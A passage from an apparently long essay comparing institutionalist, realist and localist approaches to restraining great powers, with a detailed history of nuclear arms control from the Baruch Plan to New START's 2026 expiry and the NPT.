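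The finding about enforcement is more credible because the team planned the comparison in advance. Its protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, defines enforcement broadly, as anything from legal penalties and fines to naming and shaming. The exception for trade also fits the theory well, since trading states deal with each other every day and can exclude a state that cheats.

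But the review's conclusion covers only treaties whose effects someone had measured, and more than 250,000 treaties exist. When every country has joined a treaty, there are no outsiders for comparison, so a success like the Montreal Protocol is hard to detect statistically. Governments may also sign human rights treaties because they are under pressure over abuses, and then the signatories would look bad even if the treaty helped. The review is a good reason to distrust a treaty without means of enforcement, but it is weaker evidence about a bargain between two or three powers that watch each other closely.

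### Mearsheimer against the institutionalists

Mearsheimer's main complaint is that institutions have minimal influence on what states do. He argues that the strongest states create them to keep or increase their own power, so institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and change when it does. He concedes that NATO helped prevent a third world war, but regards it as an American tool for managing the Soviet threat. He thinks the balance between the two superpowers kept Europe stable.

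Mearsheimer also takes up Grieco's objection that theorists like Keohane focused on cheating and neglected relative gains. Inspectors can catch cheating, but they can't reassure a state that expects to gain less than its rivals even if everyone complies. Mearsheimer cites Krasner's research on international communications, where governments worried little about cheating and a great deal about who would gain most. Keohane admitted that he had underemphasised relative gains.

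Keohane and Martin replied that unequal gains can make institutions more useful. States often face several possible agreements, each better for a different party, and an institution can make one of them the obvious choice or show how the gains are adding up over time. They also thought information matters at least as much in military affairs as in trade. A government that knows little about its rival has to prepare for the worst, so better information can let it take fewer precautions.

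The best evidence for relying on treaties comes from Ronald Mitchell's study of agreements against oil pollution from ships. Mitchell found that compliance depended on the type of rule. Requirements for particular kinds of tanks greatly reduced deliberate discharges. Inspectors in port can see what tanks a ship has, but hardly anyone sees what its crew discharges at sea at night. Because the same states and shipping companies were involved, Mitchell could separate the effect of the rules from that of power and interests better than most researchers can.

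Martin's study of the Falklands War in 1982 is closer to high politics. Britain won its European partners' support for trade sanctions against Argentina by linking the sanctions to a dispute over contributions to the European Community's budget. Outside the Community, only the Commonwealth and, after some delay, the United States gave significant help. Mearsheimer thought the case unimpressive because fear of cheating was not the main obstacle. His criticism does not answer the point about linkage, although cooperation among friendly states against a weaker one is an easy test for institutions.

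Mearsheimer's early forecasts have also held up poorly. In 1990 he suggested that NATO might disintegrate without a Soviet threat and that the European Community would probably weaken, but both later took in many new members. A realist can answer that Finland and Sweden joined NATO only after Russia's invasion of Ukraine frightened them, and that NATO has always depended on American forces.

In *Bound to Fail* (2019), Mearsheimer argued that the liberal order the United States had tried to spread after the Cold War undermined itself. Attempts to export democracy ran into nationalism, and open trade cost many Western workers their jobs and turned voters against it. Open trade also helped China grow into a rival, and he thought a liberal order could exist only while one liberal state dominated. Much that has happened since fits this account, including the American withdrawals, but a different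 president might have stayed in most of the 66 organisations under the same distribution of power.

Mearsheimer predicted that the United States and China would each lead their own order of institutions, with a thinner one between them for arms control and managing the world economy, because rivals need rules for these too. Keohane and Martin claim only that institutions sometimes matter, in combination with power and interests, so the two sides are closer than the titles of their articles suggest. They disagree about how much an institution adds once both rivals want a bargain. In the repeated race, inspections that expose cheating after one year instead of two reduce the weight that governments must give the future to keep the bargain from 0.58 to 0.33. Two governments whose weights fall between those figures would keep it only with inspections.

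## Relying on local self-government

Localists think the size of great powers is the underlying cause of the danger they pose. Treaties and inspections are meant to restrain these powers, but do not make them smaller.

### Size as a cause of war

Leopold Kohr, an Austrian-born economist, argued in *The Breakdown of Nations* that a state turns aggressive once it is strong enough to believe that nobody can stop it, whatever ideals it professes. Below that critical size, it behaves well because it has to. He thought this explained wars better than ideology, wicked leaders or national character did. Mearsheimer would agree with much of this, but he advises each great power to stay ahead of its rivals, whereas Kohr wanted to divide them all into units more like Swiss cantons. Kohr thought these small states would still quarrel, but that their wars would be small too.

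Kohr credited Swiss harmony to the cantons, rather than to the usual explanation that German, French and Italian speakers learned to live together. He pointed out that the German speakers could outvote everyone else, and argued that the cantons kept the peace by splitting them into many small units.

The record of past wars partly supports Kohr. The political scientist Stuart Bremer found in 1980 that strong states had taken part in far more wars since 1816 than weak ones, although a state with interests on every continent also has more to fight about. But seventeenth-century Germany consisted of hundreds of principalities and free cities, and the Thirty Years' War killed millions there. Swedish and French armies did much of the damage. Kohr could count this as evidence against large states, but it also suggests that small states are safe only if no large ones remain nearby.

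Kohr thought great powers might dissolve gradually if each of their regions had a separate vote in an international federation. He answered "No!" to the question of whether anyone will do it, and that word is the entire text of one chapter of his book.

E. F. Schumacher, an economist at Britain's National Coal Board and a friend of Kohr's, was less radical. According to the Schumacher Center for New Economics' *Scale (Guide to Chapter 5)*, the title *Small Is Beautiful* came from his publisher and the phrase from Kohr, while Schumacher always said that what mattered was the appropriate size. He argued that a rich province drains the life out of a poor one under the same government, and that a country can trade with the whole world without annexing it. He suggested that Copenhagen would now be a remote provincial city if Bismarck had taken all of Denmark in 1864. In *The idolatry of giantism*,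 he also blamed modern transport and communications for making people "footloose".

Schumacher thought people need large structures as well as small ones, and he named peace and ecology as matters that cannot be divided among localities. In *Towards a Theory of Large-Scale Organisation*, Schumacher (1973) accepted that large organisations were here to stay and looked for ways to create smallness inside them. His first principle was that a higher level should not take over what a lower level can do, and that anyone who wants to move a task upwards must prove the need. Under this rule, a village could keep its school, and a national government could easily show why it should handle missile negotiations.

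### Bioregions and federated towns

Kirkpatrick Sale, an American journalist, wanted political boundaries to follow natural ones. In a 1983 lecture, the Schumacher Center for New Economics' *Mother of All*, he defined a bioregion as an area distinguished from its surroundings by its plants, animals, water, climate, soils and landforms, and by the human cultures these have shaped. The largest kind covers several hundred thousand square miles, and he counted forty to fifty of them in North America. These contain river basins, valleys and mountain ranges, which in turn contain areas of a few thousand square miles with their own farming and customs. Each would produce its own energy, food and manufactures, and would coexist with its neighbours without a central authority. Sale (1990) considered this the best scale for human society, large enough to avoid poverty and small enough for citizens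 to influence their government.

The strongest part of the proposal is matching political boundaries to river basins, because the people who pollute the water then answer to the same government as the people who drink it. This does not work for the many pollutants that travel by air. The arguments from nature are much weaker. Sale observed that no species governs the others in a healthy habitat, but species do not have to make collective decisions as human communities do. Alexander (1990), in *Bioregionalism*, objected that such writing mystifies the region and overlooks how culture helps set its limits. A 1985 review in the Los Angeles Times, *Dwellers in the Land*, complained that Sale's plan depended on qualities that people have rarely shown in history.

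Murray Bookchin, an American anarchist thinker, rejected the idea of self-sufficient communities. In *Libertarian Municipalism* (1991), he wrote that economic interdependence had made them impossible, and he welcomed this because isolated communities can indulge their prejudices. He proposed that citizens decide policy in neighbourhood and town assemblies. Each assembly would send deputies to a council of the wider confederation, give them instructions, and could recall them. The council would only coordinate and administer what the assemblies had decided.

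If a town violated human rights or wrecked its surroundings, the majority of assemblies could stop it through the council. Bookchin denied that this would be undemocratic, since every community would have agreed to respect those rights. But to overrule an unwilling town, the majority would need police or the power to cut off money or supplies, which are among the powers of the state that Bookchin wanted to replace. He also admitted that decentralisation could produce narrow-minded communities unless a movement educated people to want something better.

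Paul Raskin, who studies possible futures for global society, calls a world of such communities eco-communalism. It is one of six scenarios in work that grew out of the Global Scenario Group, an international team. *Great Transition*, by Raskin, Banuri and colleagues, brought together the group's findings. In *Journey to Earthland* (2016), Raskin sympathises with the vision of small enterprises and face-to-face democracy, but finds it hard to see a plausible route to it in such an interdependent world, except perhaps through a collapse of civilisation. He prefers communities nested inside one another, from the village to the planet, each with its own powers.

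### Many scales instead of one

Raskin's preference is close to polycentric governance, in which many overlapping centres of decision at different scales each have some independence. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, did the most to study it. Localists want small units to hold most of the power, while Ostrom wanted several scales to share it. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared American police forces and found that small and medium-sized ones often did better than large ones at patrolling and answering calls. A crime laboratory, however, works more cheaply if it serves many forces. Ostrom concluded that a town could run its own patrols and share a laboratory with other towns.

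Many people cite Elinor Ostrom's research on common resources as evidence for localism. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she asked why some groups had managed shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals for centuries without ruining them, even though the theory of free riding predicts that each user will take too much. She identified eight features that the lasting arrangements shared and the failures mostly lacked. One of her cases, drawn from Margaret McKean's research, is the Japanese villages of Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanoka, which depended on mountain land for grass, firewood and thatch.

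| Ostrom's principle | In the villages |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Only registered households had rights to the land, and a household could not split into two without the village's permission |
| Rules that fit local conditions | The harvest of each product began on a date that suited the plants |
| Users help make the rules | An assembly of household heads took the decisions |
| Monitoring | Villagers patrolled the land and reported to the other users |
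| Graduated penalties | Fines rose with the seriousness of the offence |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Village leaders heard complaints on the spot |
| A recognised right to organise | Japan's rulers let the villages run their own commons |
| Nested layers | Groups of households shared out the work within each village |

Each group of households drew lots for a stretch of land on which to cut winter fodder. On the appointed day, every household sent one adult. After the grass had dried, the villagers tied it into equal bundles and drew lots for them. Nobody could gain by starting early or choosing the best patch without everyone else noticing.

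Mounted patrols, which villagers called detectives, looked for people who cut grass out of season. In some villages all the eligible men took turns patrolling. A detective could demand money or saké from an offender. The offender also lost the grass, his tools and his horse, and had to pay the village to get the tools and horse back. Fines were higher for serious offences and for people who were slow to make amends. In the worst cases the village could refuse all dealings with a household or banish it.

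Small first fines worked, although a simple calculation suggests they were too low to deter a purely selfish villager. Suppose stolen grass is worth 10 and detectives catch one thief in four. A thief keeps the 10 three times out of four, so a selfish villager will steal unless the fine is more than 30. Ostrom's explanation was that most users will keep a rule if they see others keeping it. This makes the commons an assurance game, in which patrols are useful mainly because they show honest villagers that they are not being cheated. A light penalty is then enough for someone who made a mistake or had a bad year, and heavy ones are reserved for the few who keep stealing.

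Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás tested the principles in a 2010 review of 91 studies and found that the evidence supported them well. They split three of the principles in two. Monitoring, for example, was divided into monitoring the users and monitoring the condition of the resource, because a village can catch every thief and still fail to notice that the forest is dying. They also warned against treating the list as a blueprint. Most of the studies covered places that researchers had chosen to visit, so they show that the principles are associated with success but leave more doubt about whether a government could produce success by copying them.

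Two of the eight principles also depend on people outside the village. One requires higher governments to leave local rules alone, and the other requires further layers of organisation for large resources. Ostrom's cases are therefore good evidence that local people can govern a pasture, but not that they can do without larger governments.

### Good leaders and local elites

Sceptics say that local government succeeds only where it happens to have a good leader. The best evidence for this view comes from fishing. Nicolás Gutiérrez, Ray Hilborn and Omar Defeo (2011) examined 130 fisheries in 44 countries that fishers and governments managed together. They scored each on eight outcomes, including the state of the fish stocks and the welfare of the community. Strong leadership was the best predictor of success, ahead of catch quotas, social cohesion and protected areas. They used "leader" to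 mean a respected, energetic local person committed to the fishery.

The finding may overstate how much leaders matter, since people describing a thriving fishery tend to credit a leader for its success. Fisheries with more of the favourable features also did better, and quotas and protected areas can outlast the person who set them up. Even so, a proposal that needs ten thousand villages to find such a leader at the same time is risky.

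A bad leader is a bigger worry than a missing one. Benjamin Olken (2007) ran a randomised trial in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Some villages learned that their chance of a government audit had risen from 4 per cent to 100 per cent. In others, officials sent hundreds of invitations to the meetings where project leaders accounted for their spending, and in some of these they also handed out anonymous comment forms. To find out how much money had disappeared, Olken had engineers dig samples from the finished roads and estimate what the roads should have cost.

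Guaranteeing that a project would be audited reduced the missing share of spending by about 8 percentage points, from roughly 28 per cent. Greater participation had little effect on average. It reduced the theft of wages, which workers noticed because the money was theirs, but not the theft of materials, which cost each villager only a little. Comment forms worked better when schools distributed them than when neighbourhood heads did. The audits also led project leaders to give more jobs to their relatives.

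James Madison argued in 1787 that a majority faction can oppress others more easily in a small society than in a large one. In *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels* (2000), the economists Pranab Bardhan and Dilip Mookherjee built a model to test whether rich and organised groups also capture local governments more easily than national ones. They found no general answer. Such groups capture a local government more easily where voters know little about politics and inequality is high, but they can also buy favour from national politicians, who need campaign money. Decentralisation may therefore weaken the elite's hold on public money in an equal, literate district, but in a district with two landlords and many labourers it probably hands the money to the landlords.

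### Exit, recall and oversight

Localists have three replies to these worries. The first is that people can leave. Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that residents who can choose among many towns will move to the ones that govern well, which gives badly governed towns a reason to improve. This works best for people with savings and portable skills. The people who depend most on a local resource are often the least able to leave it, since a farmer cannot take his field with him and a fisher who leaves may lose his right to fish.

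Bookchin relied more on recall, which allows an assembly to dismiss its deputy at any time. To use recall well, voters still have to know what the deputy has been doing. Brazil's federal government audited the spending of municipalities chosen by lottery and published the results. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2008) found that mayors whose audits had revealed corruption were less likely to win re-election, especially in places with a local radio station. Local voters removed the mayors, but they used information that federal auditors had gathered.

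Recall also cannot protect a minority from its neighbours. In Mississippi, white local officials had used their power over registration to keep most black citizens from voting. About 7 per cent of eligible black residents were registered when Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965, and about 60 per cent were two years later, after federal examiners began registering them. This nested oversight, in which a higher level checks a lower one, is the best of the three replies, but it belongs to Ostrom's polycentric view and a strict localist cannot easily use it. It also depends on the higher level's willingness to act, and in 2013 the Supreme Court disabled the part of the act that required some states and counties to get federal approval before changing their election rules.

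### Global benefits and local costs

Good local government does not solve the problem of scale. Suppose a measure against climate change costs 10 and brings the world a benefit of 1,000. A country that receives 15 per cent of the benefit would gladly pay for the measure alone. If that country breaks up into 150 equal districts, each receives a benefit of only 1, so none would pay alone and each would try to free ride on the others. They could split the cost at less than 0.07 each, but only if some larger body could collect the money. Dividing states therefore makes free riding worse for problems that depend on total effort.

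Relying on local self-government also creates more places where control can fail. If ten states have to keep a disease or a dangerous technology under control, and each has an independent 99 per cent chance of doing so, all ten will succeed about 90 per cent of the time. If a thousand districts each had the same chance, all of them would succeed only about once in 23,000 tries. Each district would have to be 99.99 per cent reliable to match the ten states. Kohr could answer that small states would be too poor to build the most dangerous weapons, but that advantage would last only as long as the weapons remained expensive.

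Ostrom thought this sort of arithmetic left out local benefits. In a 2009 paper for the World Bank, she argued that measures against climate change also bring cleaner air and lower energy bills, so cities need not wait for a global treaty. In the example above, a district would act if those benefits were worth more than 9 to it. She acknowledged that some places would still free ride and that factories might move to places with weaker rules.

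Cities have a mixed record of meeting their pledges to cut emissions. Angel Hsu and colleagues (2020) found that about 60 per cent of more than a thousand European cities in a voluntary scheme, the Covenant of Mayors, were on track to meet their targets for 2020. National and European policies probably contributed, since a city's emissions fall when the national grid gets cleaner. Samuel Markolf and colleagues at the Brookings Institution (2020) found that only 45 of the 100 largest American cities had both a target and a count of their emissions to measure it against, and about two-thirds of those were behind. If all 45 had met their targets, national emissions would have fallen by about 6 per cent.

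Even these figures may make the cities look better than they are, because most cities measure their own emissions. Kevin Gurney and colleagues (2021) compared the reports of 48 American cities with independent estimates and found that the cities had under-reported their emissions by 18 per cent on average. Adam Millard-Ball (2012) found that Californian cities with climate plans did more for the climate than those without, but he found little evidence that the plans were the cause. Residents of these cities cared more about the environment and would probably have wanted the same measures anyway.

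Regions have larger budgets and more legal powers. The US Climate Alliance, a group of about two dozen state governors, reports that its states have cut their net emissions to 24 per cent below 2005 levels. These cuts are useful when the federal government has left the international climate agreements, though the members are mostly states whose voters favour such policies. Harrison Fell and Peter Maniloff (2018) studied a group of north-eastern states that had put a price on carbon dioxide from power stations, and found that coal plants there ran less, but gas plants outside the scheme, in Pennsylvania and Ohio, ran more and offset part of the reduction in emissions.

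A higher government can also withdraw a local government's freedom to act. The federal government had long allowed California to set stricter rules for cars than the rest of the country, and the state planned to end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035. In June 2025 President Trump signed a congressional resolution revoking that permission, and California sued. Ostrom's principle that local groups need a recognised right to organise applies to a state of 39 million people as much as to a Japanese village.

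### Large neighbours

A town that declares itself a nuclear-free zone still cannot deter an attack. Suppose two rival states each have a strength of 10, and one follows Kohr's advice and divides into ten states with a strength of 1 each. Together the ten could still match the rival, but each would be tempted to let the others do the fighting. Each great power would therefore want its rivals to divide first. Breaking up the great powers would itself require mutual restraint, which would be harder to achieve than in most arms treaties because a government that has dissolved itself cannot respond if the other side cheats.

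The largest attempt to put Bookchin's ideas into practice ended badly for this reason. Biehl (2019), in *Bookchin's Libertarian Municipalism*, describes how his ideas reached Rojava, the Kurdish-led region of northern Syria, where local councils began to govern during the civil war. Critics complained that one party dominated the councils, but military weakness did them more harm. Turkey seized the district of Afrin in 2018 and a strip of land along the border in 2019, after American troops pulled back. In January 2026 Syrian government forces took much of the remaining territory, and the region's leaders agreed to merge their forces and institutions into the Syrian state.

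## A first test: the four visions and nuclear weapons

After 1945 even great powers could not be sure of defending their cities, and people from all four traditions proposed ways to deal with the atomic bomb. Controlling the bomb requires mutual restraint, so what happened to their proposals is better evidence about a race for a powerful technology than the record on trade or climate is.

### The American monopoly

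The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. Some people wanted the United States to use those years to stop any other country from getting the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that if America were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy an unfriendly country's means of making atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. He hoped the threat would be enough, but he thought an early war would be less terrible than a later one in which both sides had bombs.

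The United States never came near to starting a preventive war, although power was about to shift quickly and this was close to a textbook case for one. It had nine bombs in mid-1946 and thirteen a year later, all unassembled, and a team of 39 men needed about two days to put one together. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that a planned attack on seventy Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industry by 30 to 40 per cent, but that the Soviet army could still advance into western Europe. Officials also thought they had more time, since the CIA's best guess for the first Soviet bomb was mid-1953. A policy paper of April 1950, NSC-68, rejected preventive war partly because many Americans would find it repugnant.

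The monopoly gave America less influence than its supporters had expected. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, concludes that the bomb was too powerful to use in the political struggles of those years. Communist parties took control of most of eastern Europe while only America had it. The monopoly also alienated an ally. In 1946 Congress ended nuclear cooperation even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb, and in January 1947 British ministers decided to make their own.

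To keep its monopoly, the United States would have had to know what other countries were doing in secret. It had no inspectors in the Soviet Union and learned of the Soviet test from radioactive dust that one of its aircraft collected over the North Pacific. It could not have been confident of destroying the Soviet programme by bombing, because it did not know where all the plants were.

### The plan for an atomic authority

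In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission on atomic energy. To prepare the American position, a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department turned to consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was their most influential member. They concluded in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (reproduced by Atomic Archive) that a ban on atomic weapons policed by inspectors held no promise of adequate security. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what its owner intended.

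The consultants proposed an international authority that would do all the dangerous work: mining uranium, running the plants that produce bomb material and researching atomic explosives. Governments could operate research reactors and other safe facilities under licence. Carnegie Endowment explains that this would make verification fairly simple, because a country with its own enrichment plant would be breaking the rules whatever the plant was for. According to Atomic Archive, the consultants also saw competition over uranium as a source of "intolerable tensions", since rich deposits exist in only a few places.

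The authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among many countries. If a government seized those on its territory, everyone would notice, and other states could respond by using the plants on their own soil. Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the plan, estimated that a country would need about a year to produce a bomb after seizing a plant, or less if it had prepared in secret.

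In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch added a call for swift and certain penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or running an unlicensed plant. He also proposed that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect an offender. Time's *international faces to the sun* reported that delegates privately thought this clause unrealistic. Acheson considered it pointless because punishing a great power for building atomic bombs would mean war, and the other powers could decide to fight with or without a Security Council vote.

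The order of the stages was at least as hard for Moscow to accept.

| Stage | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | Accepts penalties without a veto | Accepts the same penalties and shares some theoretical knowledge |
| Raw materials | Admits surveyors and gives up control of its uranium | Does the same, but keeps its bombs and plants |
| Later stages | Goes without a bomb | Hands over plants and practical knowledge step by step |
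| Full control | Goes without a bomb | Stops making bombs and disposes of its stock |

The consultants insisted that control of raw materials come first and left the rest of the timetable to negotiators. In a passage that Atomic Archive reproduces, they also reassured American readers that the United States would be in "a favorable position" if the plan collapsed halfway, by which point the Soviet Union would have shown foreigners its uranium mines.

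Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, wanted disarmament to come first. Walter Bedell Smith, the US ambassador in Moscow, reported in a telegram that June that Gromyko had proposed an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. Each state would punish violators under its own laws. America would have had to disarm without any means of knowing what happened inside the Soviet Union, whereas Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory before America disarmed. On 24 July Gromyko rejected the American plan. nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), an account sympathetic to Moscow, points out that the authority would have decided by majority vote and that America could count on the majority. The Soviet government later accepted periodic inspections, but never international ownership. The talks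 reached a formal stalemate in May 1948, and the UN suspended them in November 1949.

Historians disagree about whether a better offer could have succeeded. David Holloway, a leading historian of the Soviet programme, doubts it, because Stalin wanted a bomb of his own. *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive, partly supports him, since Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks carefully but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. Barton Bernstein blamed both governments, because neither would take the risks the other required. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that news of Soviet atomic spying in early 1946 had already turned Washington against genuine sharing.

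Holloway is probably right about Stalin, who in August 1945 had ordered an all-out effort to build the bomb. But the United States never tested his intentions by offering to stop making bombs during the talks, and in July 1946 it exploded two at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Each state had good reason to think the other would race, and in an assurance game that is enough to make both race.

### How deterrence works

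Once both superpowers had the bomb, peace between them came to depend on the fear of retaliation. Such a peace is stable only if each side could still strike back after a surprise attack, which strategists call a second-strike capability. Suppose two states each have 100 missiles with one warhead apiece, in silos that take two warheads to destroy. An attacker that fires all its missiles destroys 50 of its rival's and has none left, while the rival still has 50. If each missile instead carries ten warheads, 20 missiles can destroy all 100 of the rival's silos, and the attacker keeps 80. Both states have ten times as many warheads but are less safe, because each now has a reason to fire first in a crisis. Missile submarines remove that reason as long as the other side cannot find them.

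Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make even reckless rulers careful, since everyone can see how destructive a war would be. The superpowers' conduct fits his view, as they never fought each other openly in more than forty years of hostility. The political scientist Scott Sagan replied that military organisations, not rational states, look after the weapons, and that these organisations follow routines, hide mistakes and sometimes lose control of their equipment.

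The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 supports both of them. President Kennedy blockaded Cuba after American spy planes found Soviet nuclear missiles there. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, removed them in return for a public promise not to invade the island and a secret one to take American missiles out of Turkey. Fear of war made both men bargain, as Waltz would expect. But on 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American plane without Moscow's permission, and another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace. The US Navy also dropped signalling charges around a Soviet submarine, not knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its exhausted captain wanted to fire the torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

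On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. The satellite sensors had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds. That November, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet forces put some nuclear-capable aircraft on alert. An American intelligence review in 1990 concluded that the Soviet fear of attack had been real and dangerous. The historian Simon Miles, using Warsaw Pact records, argues that Soviet leaders never believed an attack was imminent.

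The absence of nuclear war so far proves little about how safe the world has been. If the risk had been 1 per cent a year since the Soviet test of 1949, the chance of getting through the 77 years to 2026 without a nuclear war would have been about 46 per cent. At 5 per cent a year, it would have been about 2 per cent. The absence of nuclear war is therefore good evidence that the annual risk was below 5 per cent, but it is consistent with a risk of 1 per cent, which would have made a nuclear war more likely than not over the period.

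### Arms control between enemies

During the Cuban crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach Washington in readable form. In June 1963 the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the hotline, and that summer they banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. They did not have to like each other to do this because, as Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin had argued in 1961, enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants and in spending less on preparing for it.

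The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 followed from the logic of second strikes. It limited defences against missiles because a state with good defences could attack first and then stop the weakened retaliation. Each side used satellites to count the other's launchers and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, so neither had to let in foreign inspectors, who might have learned too much. Later treaties provided for inspectors, and the world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to 12,241 in January 2025, a figure that Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) takes from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The end of the Cold War caused much of this decline, since neither side still saw much use for so many weapons.

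New START, the last of these treaties, came into force in 2011. It allowed the United States and Russia each to deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, and to own up to 800 launchers in all (Kyiv Independent, *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions*, 2026). Russia stopped allowing inspections after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year, but Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US* reports that President Trump did not formally respond. Experts told Reuters that each side could deploy hundreds more warheads within a couple of years.

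Trump wanted a better treaty that would include China. The Chinese government refuses because it has about 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States have around 4,000 each. Three-way limits are also harder to design, because two rivals can both accept equality, but if each of three rivals wants as many warheads as the other two combined, they can all be satisfied only if they have none. A commission appointed by the US Congress argued in 2023 that America should prepare to deter Russia and China together, which is close to demanding as many warheads as the two combined.

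Attempts to replace the treaty have produced very little. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), a podcast by two arms control specialists, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months were up, the Moscow newspaper Коммерсантъ quoted a source who knew of no dialogue, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, and announced no negotiations on limits, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day a Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said he saw no grounds for expecting arms control talks to resume, the state news agency РИА Новости reported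 in *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026).

This leaves deterrence in place without the arrangements that made it safer. Each side can still count silos from space, but it can no longer send inspectors to check how many warheads are on a missile. In Jervis's terms, preparations for attack and defence have become harder to tell apart.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

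The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, rests on a bargain between unequal parties. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had all tested a bomb before 1967, could keep their weapons. They promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament and not to help others get the bomb. All other members agreed to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

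The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, carries out the inspections. Its staff compare a country's records with their own measurements of uranium and plutonium, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. The measurements are imprecise, a weakness the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants would have spotted. If a large plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it to within 1 per cent, 80 kilograms could go missing within the margin of error, and the agency assumes that 8 kilograms are enough for a bomb. Inspectors also used to visit only the sites that governments declared. After the Gulf War of 1991 they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a complex they had been inspecting. Since 1997 the agency has therefore asked members to accept an additional agreement that lets them visit undeclared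 sites.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Pakistan tested in 1998, and Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has the bomb.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found that it had probably separated more plutonium than it admitted. The treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, suspended it, finally left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Verification worked in this case, but enforcement failed because North Korea's rulers valued the bomb more than the trade they lost to Security Council sanctions, and China did not want their state to collapse.

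Critics of the treaty most often say it applies a double standard. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister who soon became foreign minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid". The five recognised nuclear states also hold vetoes on the UN Security Council, so it cannot punish them for failing to disarm. In 2008 the United States persuaded other suppliers to sell nuclear technology to India, which had stayed outside the treaty, while it pressed Iran, a member, to stop enriching uranium. The two cases were not quite alike, because Iran had hidden its enrichment plant from inspectors. In 2017 frustrated governments adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

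Defenders of the older treaty answer that it benefits states without the bomb a good deal. Two neighbours that fear each other's nuclear research can both forgo weapons if inspectors reassure them, which is cheaper and safer than an arms race. An unequal treaty can solve their assurance game even if the great powers never disarm.

Its record is better than expected. In March 1963 Kennedy feared that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There are nine today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, while Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union. But Kennedy based his forecast largely on how many countries could build a bomb, and many of them may never have wanted one. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) tried to correct for this, since states without nuclear ambitions are more likely to join,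 and still found that membership made a state less likely to seek the bomb.

American dominance also deserves part of the credit. West Germany and Japan could do without the bomb because the United States promised to defend them. In the 1970s South Korea planned to buy a French plant for separating plutonium, and American officials made it drop the plan by warning that the alliance was at stake. They could cite the treaty, but they were able to enforce it because South Korea relied on American protection.

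The treaty's members meet about every five years to review it. The conference that ended on 22 May 2026 failed to agree on a final document, as did the conferences of 2015 and 2022. Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) notes that the last agreed text dates from 2010. According to Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the main dispute was over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on it. Iran objected, and complained that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites that were under international inspection. The draft also no longer called for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START.

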